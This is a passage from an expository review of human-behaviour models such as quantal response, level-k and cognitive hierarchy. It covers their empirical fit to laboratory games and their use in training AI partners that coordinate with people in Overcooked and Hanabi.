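These numbers look enormous because they compound over many choices. One tenth of the data is about 1,400 choices, so a score of 110.5 means the model gave a typical choice about 1.2 times the probability that random guessing gave it. In a game with three actions, that is 40% instead of 33%. Even the winning model cannot reliably predict what a particular person will do, though some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because different people choose differently in the same game.

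### The simpler model

Quantal level-k predicted people best, though some of its fitted parameter values were odd. It put 32% of people at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. The fitted β was 0.16 for level-1 people, but level-2 people acted as if it were 0.05, meaning they expected level-1 people to be much more careless than they were.

This may be because people find it hard to work out what others will do, but it may also be an artifact of the model. In quantal level-k, level-2 people have no separate belief about how many level-0 people there are. If real people expect to meet some players who choose at random, the model can approximate that expectation only by making level-1 people look more random than they are.

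Wright and Leyton-Brown tested 29 versions of the model. The versions differed in the number of levels, in whether all levels had the same β, in whether people judged other people's β correctly, and in whether people responded only to the level just below them or to a mixture of all lower levels. Among versions with up to six parameters, the best predictors for each number of parameters all had people respond to a mixture of lower levels and judge β correctly. Nearly all of them gave everyone the same β. This supports the second explanation, because once the model has people expect some level-0 opponents, it no longer has to assume that people misjudge each other's carelessness.

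The researchers recommend quantal cognitive hierarchy with a Poisson distribution of levels. With only two parameters to fit, τ and β, it outscored the original five-parameter quantal level-k. Another version had the highest score in the table, but its results varied more from one set of unseen games to another.

Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest starting with τ = 1.12 and β = 0.20, with payoffs in US cents, and then fitting both values to the population and task. At that τ, a third of people are at level 0. At that β, a person with two options picks the better one 88% of the time if it is worth 10 cents more, and 55% of the time if it is worth 1 cent more.

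The comparison also contradicts Camerer and colleagues' suggestion that people take an average of 1.5 steps in the plain cognitive hierarchy. Wright and Leyton-Brown give a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59 for this average in their introduction, but 0.70 to 0.76 in their detailed analysis. Both ranges are far below 1.5 and imply that roughly half of people or more are at level 0, meaning they do not think about the other player at all. In the four games with more than five actions per player, the estimate fell to 0.22, which would put 80% of people at level 0.

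These figures depend on how each model explains mistakes, so they shouldn't be read as a measure of how little people think. In the plain cognitive hierarchy, everyone above level 0 responds perfectly to their beliefs, so mistakes by players who do think have to be counted as level-0 choices. Adding quantal response allows those players to make mistakes, and the estimate of τ rises to 1.12. An AI designer who takes τ from one of these models and uses it in the other will misrepresent the population.

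### Noise that depends on the game

The pooled data covered only 142 games, which researchers had mostly designed to test particular theories. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used computer-generated games. Each game had two players with two actions each, and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. The total of 2,416 games counts each payoff table twice, once from each player's side. Of the 4,900 people recruited online, 4,673 finished, and they made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 games with a new partner every time, and saw no results until the end.

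With about 39 choices per game, the researchers could train a neural network to predict how many people would choose each action. The network received only the payoffs and contained no theory of how people reason. Because it can learn almost any regular pattern, its accuracy is a reasonable estimate of how well any model could do with this information. Zhu and colleagues used it to define a model's completeness:

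completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network)

If random guessing has an error of 0.10, the network 0.02 and a theory 0.06, the theory's completeness is 50%, because it reduces the error half as much as the network does. A model that scores 100% predicts as well as the network, but not necessarily perfectly.

Nash equilibrium scored 22%. The quantal level-1 model from the stag hunt, with risk aversion added, scored 82%. (Risk-averse people prefer a certain 20 points to an even chance of 0 or 40.) This model uses the same few parameter values in every game and captures about four fifths of what the network captured.

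Most of the remaining improvement came from letting the noise vary between games. Zhu and colleagues trained additional networks to take a game's payoffs and output two numbers, the β of the person choosing and the β that this person attributes to the other player. An ordinary quantal level-2 model using these numbers scored 96%. Allowing the mixture of levels to vary as well raised the score by only one point. The games seem to have differed more in how reliably people carried out their steps of reasoning than in how many steps they took.

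The fitted β averaged 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from others. People apparently respond to payoffs much more sharply than they think others do, as Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-2 people did. The same doubt applies here, since a level-2 person who expects some others to choose at random would look much the same.

Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that went with noisier play, meaning a lower β, and combined them into an index of game complexity. These features included the number of steps of reasoning needed to reach the equilibrium and how much a player had to trade a gain in one case against a loss in another. The size and spread of the payoffs also mattered, as did inequality between the players.

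In games with a high index, people's choices depended less on the difference in expected payoff. Suppose one action is worth 2 points more than the other, and β is 1 in an easy game and 0.2 in a hard one. Then 88% of people will choose the better action in the easy game but only 60% in the hard one, though the loss from choosing wrongly is the same. The standard formula bases the error rate on the size of the loss, so it leaves out the effect of how hard that loss is to see.

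A designer who fits one β to both games will get a value in between. The resulting AI will rely on people too much when the choice is hard and too little when it is easy. It may also mistake confusion for preference, because it will overestimate how well a choice in a hard game reflects what the person wants.

The researchers checked the index in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people. People took longer over games with a higher index and were less certain that they had chosen well. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in either. It does measure something about difficulty, but there must be much more to difficulty than it includes. The games were also very simple, with every payoff on the screen and at most 50 cents at stake. The researchers left out games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the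 other wants to differ, because they have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action.

### Can a noise model explain anything?

A model whose noise varies from game to game is harder to prove wrong. With two actions, some value of β will match any result in which most people choose the action with the higher expected payoff, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. If Zhu and colleagues had picked a β for each game after seeing the choices, a good fit would have meant little. Instead, they used networks that computed β from the payoffs alone, and scored those networks on held-out data.

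The general theory of quantal response equilibrium is more permissive still. Haile and colleagues proved that it can fit any behaviour, even under strong restrictions on the random disturbances. This includes behaviour that looks like clear evidence against the theory. In the stag hunt, for example, if 60% of people hunt stag, then stag is worth 2.4 on average and hare is worth 3, so most people are choosing the worse option.

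But suppose that people see the value of hare correctly and misjudge stag. Each person has a 60% chance of seeing stag as 1 point better than it is and a 40% chance of seeing it as 1.5 points worse. These errors average out to zero, so people are not biased in the usual sense. Stag looks worth 3.4 to 60% of people, who hunt it, and 0.9 to the rest, who don't, so 60% hunting stag is an equilibrium after all. A theorist could produce 30% or 90% just as easily by choosing other errors that average zero.

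One reply, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), which a draft of Haile and colleagues' paper had prompted, proposed four conditions on how people respond to payoffs:

- every action has some chance of being chosen;
- a small change in payoffs causes only a small change in choices;
- raising the payoff of an action makes people choose it more often;
- people choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

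The last condition excludes the 60% in the stag hunt. The logit formula satisfies all four.

Haile and colleagues' proof counts against a common kind of evidence for quantal response, where researchers choose the noise to suit one experiment and then report that the theory fits. An AI designer should be just as suspicious of a human model whose noise someone has tuned separately for each task. The proof does not count against the logit version that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested, because that version had to use a single β for all the games, so the data could have contradicted it. On the pooled data, it predicted less accurately than the models of limited steps.

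### What people do before they reason about others

Another weak point of both the step models and their quantal versions is the assumption that level-0 people choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown later used the same ten datasets to test which combination of six simple rules for level-0 behaviour best predicted play in unseen games.

Four rules survived:

- choose the action with the highest possible payoff;
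- choose the action with the best worst case;
- choose an action that can lead to the most equal payoffs;
- choose the action that would be best if the other player did the same.

In the winning model, each rule has a weight, and the remaining weight goes to random choice. Fairness had by far the largest weight of the four rules, followed by the highest possible payoff. Adding either of the other two rules improved the fit to known games but worsened predictions of new ones.

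The new starting point improved level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy, although Wright and Leyton-Brown had selected the rules only for the last. The two weaker models improved the most, so the three models' performance became much more similar. Some of quantal cognitive hierarchy's apparent advantage must have come from its extra complexity making up for a poor model of people who don't reason about others.

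Even with the better rules, the model put 37% of people at level 0. Adding graded versions of the rules, so that an action with the second-highest payoff could also be attractive, raised the estimate to 65%. These estimates don't support economists' common assumption that level 0 exists only in the minds of people at level 1. People at level 0 aren't necessarily careless, because someone who looks for a fair outcome may think hard about a game without predicting the other player.

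Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, found that the choice of level-0 rules also matters for inferring what people want. They had people play games with three actions each, and treated each payoff as some units of a good plus an amount of money. The players saw only the total payoffs. Each model was then used to estimate the value of one unit of the good from the players' choices. Nash equilibrium gave the worst estimates, and quantal cognitive hierarchy with a noisy version of the four rules gave the best. Most of the improvement came from the level-0 rules, and the choice between theories of strategic reasoning mattered less. This is because people who look for the highest payoff, unlike those who choose at random, reveal a good deal about their preferences even when they ignore the other players.

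The rules change the prediction for the stag hunt, but not enough to change the AI's choice. A person who looks for the highest payoff hunts stag, as does one who asks what would be best if both players did the same. A person who looks for the best worst case hunts hare. Fairness favours neither action, because the payoffs are equal whenever both players make the same choice. The highest-payoff rule has more weight than the worst-case rule, so more than half of level-0 people should hunt stag. But random choice has nearly half the total weight, which keeps that share well below the 75% at which stag becomes the better response, so a level-1 person should still prefer hare.

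### When both players want the same thing

The experiments so far mix games of conflict with games of common interest. Wright and Leyton-Brown got essentially the same ranking of models when they sorted games by the number and type of their equilibria. But these results don't establish how people behave when both parties want the same outcome and only have to find the same way to reach it, which is the situation that matters most for a cooperative AI.

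Suppose two people each write down a colour and win a prize if they match, and the prize is the same for every colour. The standard level-k model predicts that both choose at random. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random and so has no reason to prefer any colour, and neither does a player at any higher level. The usual solution of quantal response equilibrium is also random choice. With ten colours, both models therefore predict a match one time in ten.

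People do far better than this because some answers stand out. Economists call these answers focal points. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), after asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied focal points in *The Nature of Salience* by giving two groups of students the same questions. The first group, of 88 students, could write any answer. The second group, of 90, earned money when their answers matched those of an unknown partner. Asked for a colour, 39% of the first group wrote blue and 33% wrote red, while 59% of the second group wrote red and 28% wrote blue. Asked for a positive number, 40% of the second group wrote 1, which was not the most common answer in the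 first group.

Two theories could explain how people do this. A cognitive hierarchy can start from level-0 people who pick whatever comes to mind instead of choosing at random. Level-1 people then choose what they think most people would pick, and higher levels follow. In the rival theory, team reasoning, people ask which rule would be best for the pair if both followed it, and then follow that rule without first predicting what anyone will do. If a list contains three tropical islands and one cold industrial town, almost nobody would pick the town for its own sake, but the rule "choose the odd one out" would lead both players to it.

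The switch from blue to red seems to favour team reasoning, since people trying to match did not choose the most popular colour. But they may have wrongly thought that most people would pick red. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested for this in *Explaining Focal Points* by adding a third task. Some people picked freely, some earned money for guessing what the pickers had chosen, and some earned money for matching each other. People trying to match should choose what the guessers choose if they follow a cognitive hierarchy, but if they reason as a team, they should choose something else whenever another answer offers a clearer rule.

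Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind and got opposite results. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the cognitive hierarchy model. They concluded from these results and from participants' questionnaire responses that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. This makes it harder to rely on a single model of a cooperative partner, because the payoffs gave participants the same reason to coordinate in both experiments.

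Small differences in payoffs can also stop people from coordinating on a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between the labels X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. When each player earned $5 for a match on either label, 76% chose X, which is enough for 64% of random pairs to match. When a match on X instead paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and a match on Y paid the reverse, 78% of first players chose X but only 28% of second players did. The matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

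Before the researchers raised the larger payment to $6, most people chose the label that paid their partner more. At $6, most people chose the label that paid them more, and 46% of pairs matched. At $10, 47% matched.

Level-k can explain the reversal. Suppose a level-1 person expects the partner to choose the partner's own favourite label 52% of the time. Choosing that label too is then worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. When the larger payment is $5.10, holding out for one's own favourite is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so it is better to give way. When the larger payment is $6, holding out is worth $2.88, so it is better to hold out. A pair reasoning as a team should have ignored the ten-cent difference and used the label X as before. Team reasoning may therefore work only when payoffs are equal, or at least don't draw attention to who gets more.

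In an assistance game the person and the AI receive the same reward, so their payoffs don't differ in this way. People used labels most successfully in this case, but an AI can take advantage of that only if its human model includes what stands out to people. A theory that uses only the payoffs leaves this out, and so does Zhu and colleagues' neural network. The network's only inputs were payoffs, and its data came from an experiment that shuffled the order of the options to cancel any effect of their position.

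Adding labels to level 0 does not fully solve the problem either. *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) tested this approach in three games with the same kinds of labels. Players wanted to match in one game and to differ in another, and in the third one player hid and the other searched. Level-0 players ignore the other player's aims, so they should be drawn to the same labels in all three games. The paper rejected the joint assumption that level-0 behaviour and the mixture of levels were the same in each game. An AI that has learned which labels attract people's attention when they compete may still have to learn separately which ones they choose when they are trying to match.

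## Does noisy rationality prepare an AI to work with people in Overcooked?

Unlike in the laboratory games, where people made one choice and moved on, people playing Overcooked make hundreds of choices in a row with the same partner, so their habits matter. In the most direct test in Overcooked, noisy rationality predicted people's actions poorly and made a poor practice partner for an AI. Its central idea worked much better when researchers applied the noise to a person's whole way of playing instead of to each action.

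### The cooking game

Most later studies draw on the version of the game that Carroll and colleagues built. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion. In three minutes of play, or about 1,200 steps, one person working alone can deliver roughly 11 soups in the most cramped kitchen.

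There are five standard kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, where the cooks have to travel in compatible directions.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to a different part of the work.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so that neither can make a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit has a long way round, and passing onions across the counter saves the walk.

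In their 2019 study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three AIs. The first AI had trained by self-play, the second in a population of agents that all trained with one another, and the third with a clone of human players. The AI trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01 against the self-play AI and p < 0.01 against the population-trained AI). In some kitchens, a person playing with this AI outscored two people playing together.

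The self-play AI often failed because it acted as if its partner would play the way it did. In Asymmetric Advantages it used only the top pot, while people used both. It would wait for a person to deliver the soup from the top pot when the person had gone to fill the bottom one. The AI trained with the clone used both pots.

The clone may have helped for some reason other than resembling people. Carroll and colleagues considered whether it helped by behaving more erratically than a self-play agent, which would lead the AI into a wider variety of situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population should also have provided variety but did not help. They suggested testing the explanation by training one AI on arbitrary kitchens, without any human model, and seeing whether it learned to work with people. Other researchers ran this experiment six years later.

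### The walker who takes the slow route

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested noisy rationality on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people cooking together in the Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination kitchens. The model had to predict a person's next action at each step. In all three kitchens it did no better than random guessing, even though it was given people's goal of delivering soup.

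One reason is that people stood still more often than they did anything else. A near-optimal cook seldom has a reason to stand still, so the model gave this action too little probability. When the researchers left those steps out, the model's predictions improved, but a clone still did better. They had also set β to 10, the noisiest setting at which simulated cooks still delivered soup, instead of fitting it to the recordings. A fitted β would have done at least as well as random guessing, which is how the model behaves at β = 0. But no value of β would have solved a second problem, which Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate with a person walking to work.

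The walker can choose between several routes, and we know they want to get to the office quickly. On each of the first four days, they take the same route, which is not the fastest. Most people would predict that they will take it again on the fifth day, but the Boltzmann model still predicts the fastest route.

To see why, suppose there are two routes, the fast one is worth 1 point more than the slow one, and β is 2. The trajectory version of the Boltzmann formula makes the probability of a whole week proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each day gets its own factor:

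exp(β·[R₁ + R₂ + … + R₅]) = exp(β·R₁) × exp(β·R₂) × … × exp(β·R₅)

Each day's choice is therefore independent of the others, and the probability of the slow route is always 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. Four slow days in a row have a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Yet even after four slow days, the model still gives the slow route a 12% chance on day five. In Overcooked, too, the formula makes the next action depend only on the current state of the kitchen, not on anything the person did before.

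The model treats every error as independent and random, but the walker's error is systematic and may come from habit or from never having compared the routes. An AI that did not already know the goal might conclude that the walker likes the slow route.

### Noise over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan kept the exponential formula but applied it to policies. In their model, a person settles on a complete way of behaving and then sticks to it:

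P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

J(π) is the total reward the person can expect from following policy π, with later rewards discounted. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but any particular person may have a bad habit. Each action the person takes is then evidence about which policy they follow, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(π | actions so far) ∝ P(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ)

To predict the next action, the model averages the predictions of all the policies, weighted by these updated probabilities.

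Suppose the walker could have only three policies: always take the fast route, always take the slow one, or toss a coin each morning. We measure J as the average reward per day, which only changes the scale of β. At β = 2, the policies' weights are then e², e⁰ and e¹, so their starting probabilities are 67%, 9% and 24%. One slow day rules out the first policy, and each further slow day makes the coin toss less likely. The table shows the predicted chance that the walker takes the slow route after taking it on every earlier day.

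| Noise applies to | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each day's choice | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| the whole policy | 21% | 71% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

Nobody can list every policy for Overcooked, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the state of the kitchen and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list produces a different cook. The aim is to bring the network's distribution of cooks, q, as close as possible to P. The standard measure of the gap between them is the average over q of log q(π) − log P(π). Since log P(π) equals β·J(π) minus a constant, closing the gap means maximising

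β × (average reward of the cooks) + (entropy of q)

where entropy measures how varied the cooks are. Training therefore favours cooks who deliver soup in many different ways. The researchers also started from a distribution that favoured cooks who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. Predictions were worse without this preference, which suggests that real cooks are consistent too.

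They then had 50,000 of these cooks play the game and trained a second network to predict a cook's next action from everything that cook had done so far. None of this used recordings of people. The model came close to the clone's cross-entropy on the real players by adapting to each person within a three-minute game. On steps where people did something other than stand still, the action it rated most likely was right slightly less often than the clone's.

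To test how much knowing the goal contributed, the researchers ran a control experiment that repeated the procedure with cooks drawn without regard to reward. This version seemed to rival the clone mostly because it kept predicting that people would stand still, and it predicted poorly when they did anything else. A model therefore has to account for what people are trying to achieve, not only for the consistency of their behaviour.

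Laidlaw and Dragan next trained AIs with each human model as a partner. The AIs trained with Boltzmann-rational cooks tended to cooperate poorly. Those trained with cooks from the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens and came close to the AI trained with a clone, though they did not consistently beat it.

This second test used a human proxy as the partner instead of real people. That may have favoured the AI that had trained with a clone, because its training and test partners were made by the same method from the same pool of players.

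AIs that could use a record of their partner's earlier actions did about as well as AIs that saw only the current state of the kitchen. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the AI benefits by working out its partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that AIs with memory are just harder to train. But perhaps the AIs benefited from practicing with many different cooks, whether or not they could tell which one they were working with.

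### Practice with a population

If the benefit comes from variety, an AI may not need a model of people at all. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved a copy of each before training, at the point where it earned half its final reward, and at the end. Then they trained a new AI to play with all 96 copies. Because the copies no longer learned, the new AI had to do all the adapting.

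The copies therefore differed in both conventions and skill. The agents in Carroll and colleagues' population had trained with one another, which encourages agents to play the same way. That may be why that population had helped so little.

In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various AIs. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play AI delivered more soup than teams with any other AI, including one that had trained with a model that imitated human players. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play AI as a partner. It was less rigid than the others. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other AIs strongly favoured one.

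The AI needed to practise with the unskilled copies to do well. With a human proxy, its team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the AI had practised with fully trained partners alone. With a partner that acted at random, the team delivered 8.6 and 1.0 soups respectively. Real people also did significantly better with the AI that had practised with unskilled partners. A half-trained agent makes mistakes because of what it hasn't learned, and it tends to repeat them because it has stopped learning. Its errors are therefore more like the walker's than like fresh noise.

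This trial is weaker evidence against human models than it looks. The rival AI had practised with a single clone, which the researchers had made from half of the five games recorded in each kitchen. The trial compared one imitation of a person with 96 artificial partners, so it doesn't show how well an AI would have done after practising with 96 good imitations. Strouse and colleagues themselves suggest combining human-like play with variety.

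People also follow different conventions, as Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) found in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* when they tested four AIs with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only the AI trained with deliberately different conventions beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

### Varied kitchens, varied habits

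In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained an AI only by self-play, but in kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. They then tested it with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens it had not seen. It scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens. So an AI can learn to work with strangers even if it practises only with itself.

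An older method called E3T scored highest in that trial. In E3T, the practice partner sometimes acts at random, and the AI learns to predict its partner's actions. Fresh noise can therefore be useful in training even if it describes people badly. (E3T's noise is cruder than the Boltzmann kind, because a serious error is as likely as a minor one.) But people rated the AI trained in varied kitchens above E3T. They found it more adaptive and less frustrating, and it collided with them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that this AI sometimes lost points by adapting to people who were playing badly.

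In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of imperfect partner. They penalised the practice partner for coming near a particular state, such as standing in a certain place, and varied the state during training. The partner still had to deliver soup, so it learned a detour and kept to it, much like the walker. In a trial with 40 people, the resulting AI scored highest in all five kitchens, ahead of rivals including E3T, Fictitious Co-Play and the method of Jha and colleagues. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated the cooperation as smoother.

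Kang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and tested the resulting AIs in Counter Circuit alongside AIs from separate training runs. The full method scored 168 points. Without the partners that took detours, it scored 38, the same as E3T, which uses the same random actions and partner prediction. This suggests that practice with repeated deviations helps beyond what practice with random ones provides.

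The researchers also controlled how costly the detours were. If ΔV is the value a pair loses when a state is blocked, the chance of blocking that state is

P(state) ∝ exp(−β·ΔV)

with β rising from 0 to 1 during training. This has the same form as Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution, since a habit becomes exponentially rarer the more it costs. When Kang and colleagues chose the states uniformly instead, the score fell from 168 to 119. Noisy rationality may therefore be a good guide to which habits a practice partner should have, even though it is a poor guide to the next action. However, this evidence comes from AIs playing with AIs, and the researchers tuned their method's settings for each environment.

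*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated partners hidden preferences. One partner disliked standing still, for example, and another avoided picking up dishes. The researchers trained an agent for each of 36 such partners to respond to that partner as well as possible. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read the last five games with a partner and choose the action that partner's agent would have taken. When they switched the transformer's partner without warning, it recovered within six games.

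In a trial in Coordination Ring, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four AIs. The scores and ratings were:

| AI | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the last five games (CooT) | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with a population made as varied as possible | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitates the agents that respond best to each partner | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
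| Trained with partners that had hidden preferences | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The first and last AIs drew on the same population of partners, so the range of partners cannot explain the gap between them. The first had access to many more of its partner's past actions. Its lead over the second is less certain because their margins of error overlap.

Scores with simulated partners were also a poor guide to scores with people. In the same kitchen, the AI in the last row had scored 41.1 with simulated partners, and the AI in the first row had scored 38.3. With people, the AI in the first row scored much higher than the AI in the last row. Laidlaw and Dragan's cooperation test used a different kind of simulated partner, so its ranking might also change with people.

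Zhang and colleagues, whose agent practised with varied partners in varied kitchens, found signs that it had learned to judge skill. A simple classifier could distinguish AI partners from early, middle and late stages of training using only the agent's internal state. Of the 73 people in the trial, those the classifier placed in the late stage reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose. The agent also used this information. In one situation, with two onions in the upper pot and one in the nearer pot, it tended to use the nearer pot if its partner was skilled but walk to the upper pot if its partner was unskilled, which made sure that at least one soup got started. People rated the agent more adaptive and less frustrating than its rivals.

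### Partners with slow reactions

The simulated partners described so far have unusual habits or too little training, but they see everything and react instantly. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built partners with human limits on reaction time and perception. They used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One player controlled the main engine and the other controlled the side thrusters, so neither could land alone.

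Their simulated partners act on information that is 80 to 110 milliseconds old, take about another 70 milliseconds to carry out an action, and then must wait before starting a new one. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt, following a psychological law that the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the size of what is observed. Each partner learns to play as well as it can within these limits. This is another form of bounded rationality, in which mistakes come from specific physical and mental limits rather than a general noise term like β.

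The limits made the partners play more like people in some ways. Simmons and colleagues had 20 people play the game alone and compared 22 features of their play with that of the simulated partners. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, partners with human limits 1.62 times, and partners without them 6.12 times. On an overall measure of distance from the human group, the limited partners scored 4.12 and the unlimited ones 7.41. The distance between two random halves of the human group was only 1.19.

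The limits did not reproduce people's habits, though. People favoured one side when using the thrusters, with a bias of 0.34 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.10 for the limited partners and 0.17 for the unlimited ones. As in Overcooked, people also did nothing more often than the model predicted, leaving both controls alone 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the limited partners.

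An AI trained with 45 of these limited partners did no better overall than one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. They averaged 251 and 244 across four types of simulated partner, and the difference was within the margin of error on the types that neither had trained with. The AI trained with limited partners was the only one that did better with unfamiliar types than with its own, but its own type was the hardest for every AI, so its scores had more room to rise with the others. When the paper appeared in October 2026, a planned study with 100 participants, meant to test whether this training helps an AI work with real people, had not yet been run.

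### Likeness to people, or just variety?

No trial with real people included an AI trained with Boltzmann-rational partners or with partners from Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution. The case against noisy rationality is therefore strong for predicting actions, which was tested on real human play, but weaker for training, which was tested with a proxy for people. The success of population training doesn't rule out a benefit from a good human model.

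More variety is not always better. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in several populations differed in their choice of actions. Their own population scored 0.30, and the one built by Sarkar and colleagues' method scored 0.43. Yet the AI that had practised with the less varied population did better with people, though it also had the advantage of varied kitchens. The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that the kind of difference matters, and that persistent habits are especially useful if they don't harm performance too much. A designer who chooses partners for these qualities makes assumptions about people, even if the final AI contains no formula for human behaviour.

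Population training also has a limit that doesn't show up in a standard game of Overcooked, where everyone wants the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomato soup to the game and describes a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play AI still added onions to the same pot, which produced worthless soups. All of its practice partners had been trying to maximise the same score, so it had never needed to infer a partner's preferences. A designer can give the simulated partners preferences of their own, but has to guess in advance which ones people might have. And as Laidlaw and Dragan point out, an AI trained this way has no explicit model of how people act, so it can't use one to infer what a person wants from their actions.

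## Do models of step-by-step reasoning help an AI coordinate in Hanabi?

An AI can play Overcooked well without inferring why its partner did something, because it can see the whole kitchen. In the card game Hanabi, each player knows things the other doesn't, so they have to infer much of what they need from each other's choices. Level-k reasoning has worked well for training AIs to play Hanabi, but the evidence that it describes how people play is much weaker.

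### A hint that means more than it says

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to build a stack of each colour, from 1 to 5. Each card they add scores a point, so the top score is 25.

On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match it. The pair starts with eight hints and gets one back whenever a player discards a card or completes a stack. The pair loses a life whenever a player plays a card that doesn't fit any stack. Under the usual scoring, a pair that loses all three lives gets 0, however many cards it has played.

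Hints are too scarce for players to learn the colour and number of every card before playing it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who is told that a card is green. If the pair has agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this card". Further conventions can build on that one. For example, if the player does something else, the partner can infer that this action was even more urgent than playing the green card.

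Agents that train together develop such conventions easily and now play almost perfectly with copies of themselves. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), two copies of an agent called Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points and got a perfect score in 78% of games. But these conventions rarely work with unfamiliar partners. In tests by Hu and colleagues, agents trained by an earlier self-play method averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

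The 2020 paper that described the lever game proposed a remedy called Other-Play. In the lever game, Other-Play shuffles the labels on the nine identical levers while the agents train, so they learn to pull the one lever that differs. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours one player sees, which rules out conventions such as "red means discard your oldest card".

Other-Play agents from separate training runs average 21.77 points when paired in Hanabi. They also seem to cope with differences in programming. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found that in a game called Yokai, they cooperated about as well across different implementations of the method. But Other-Play does not remove conventions about numbers. Its Hanabi agents usually name a card's number to show that it is playable, and they averaged only 4.05 points with a partner that uses colours for this.

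### Learning to respond to the level below

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, built their agents on level-k reasoning instead. Their level-0 agent makes random legal moves, so its hints reveal almost nothing beyond their literal content. Each higher level, up to level 5, learns by trial and reward to respond to the one below. Level 1 averages 0.03 points with its random partner, which soon wastes all three lives, but level 5 averages more than 22 with level 4.

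At first the researchers trained one level at a time, for 24 hours each. The level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The pair lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the training partner and in about 20% with the others. In most of these lost games, the agent estimated that it would gain from the fatal play and lose from discarding or hinting, both of which were safe. It had learned the quirks of one partner, and its estimates were unreliable in situations that this partner never caused.

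The researchers then trained all the levels at the same time, and each level regularly fetched the latest version of the one below it. The level-5 agent now averaged 23.47 points with its own level 4 and 23.16 with the others.

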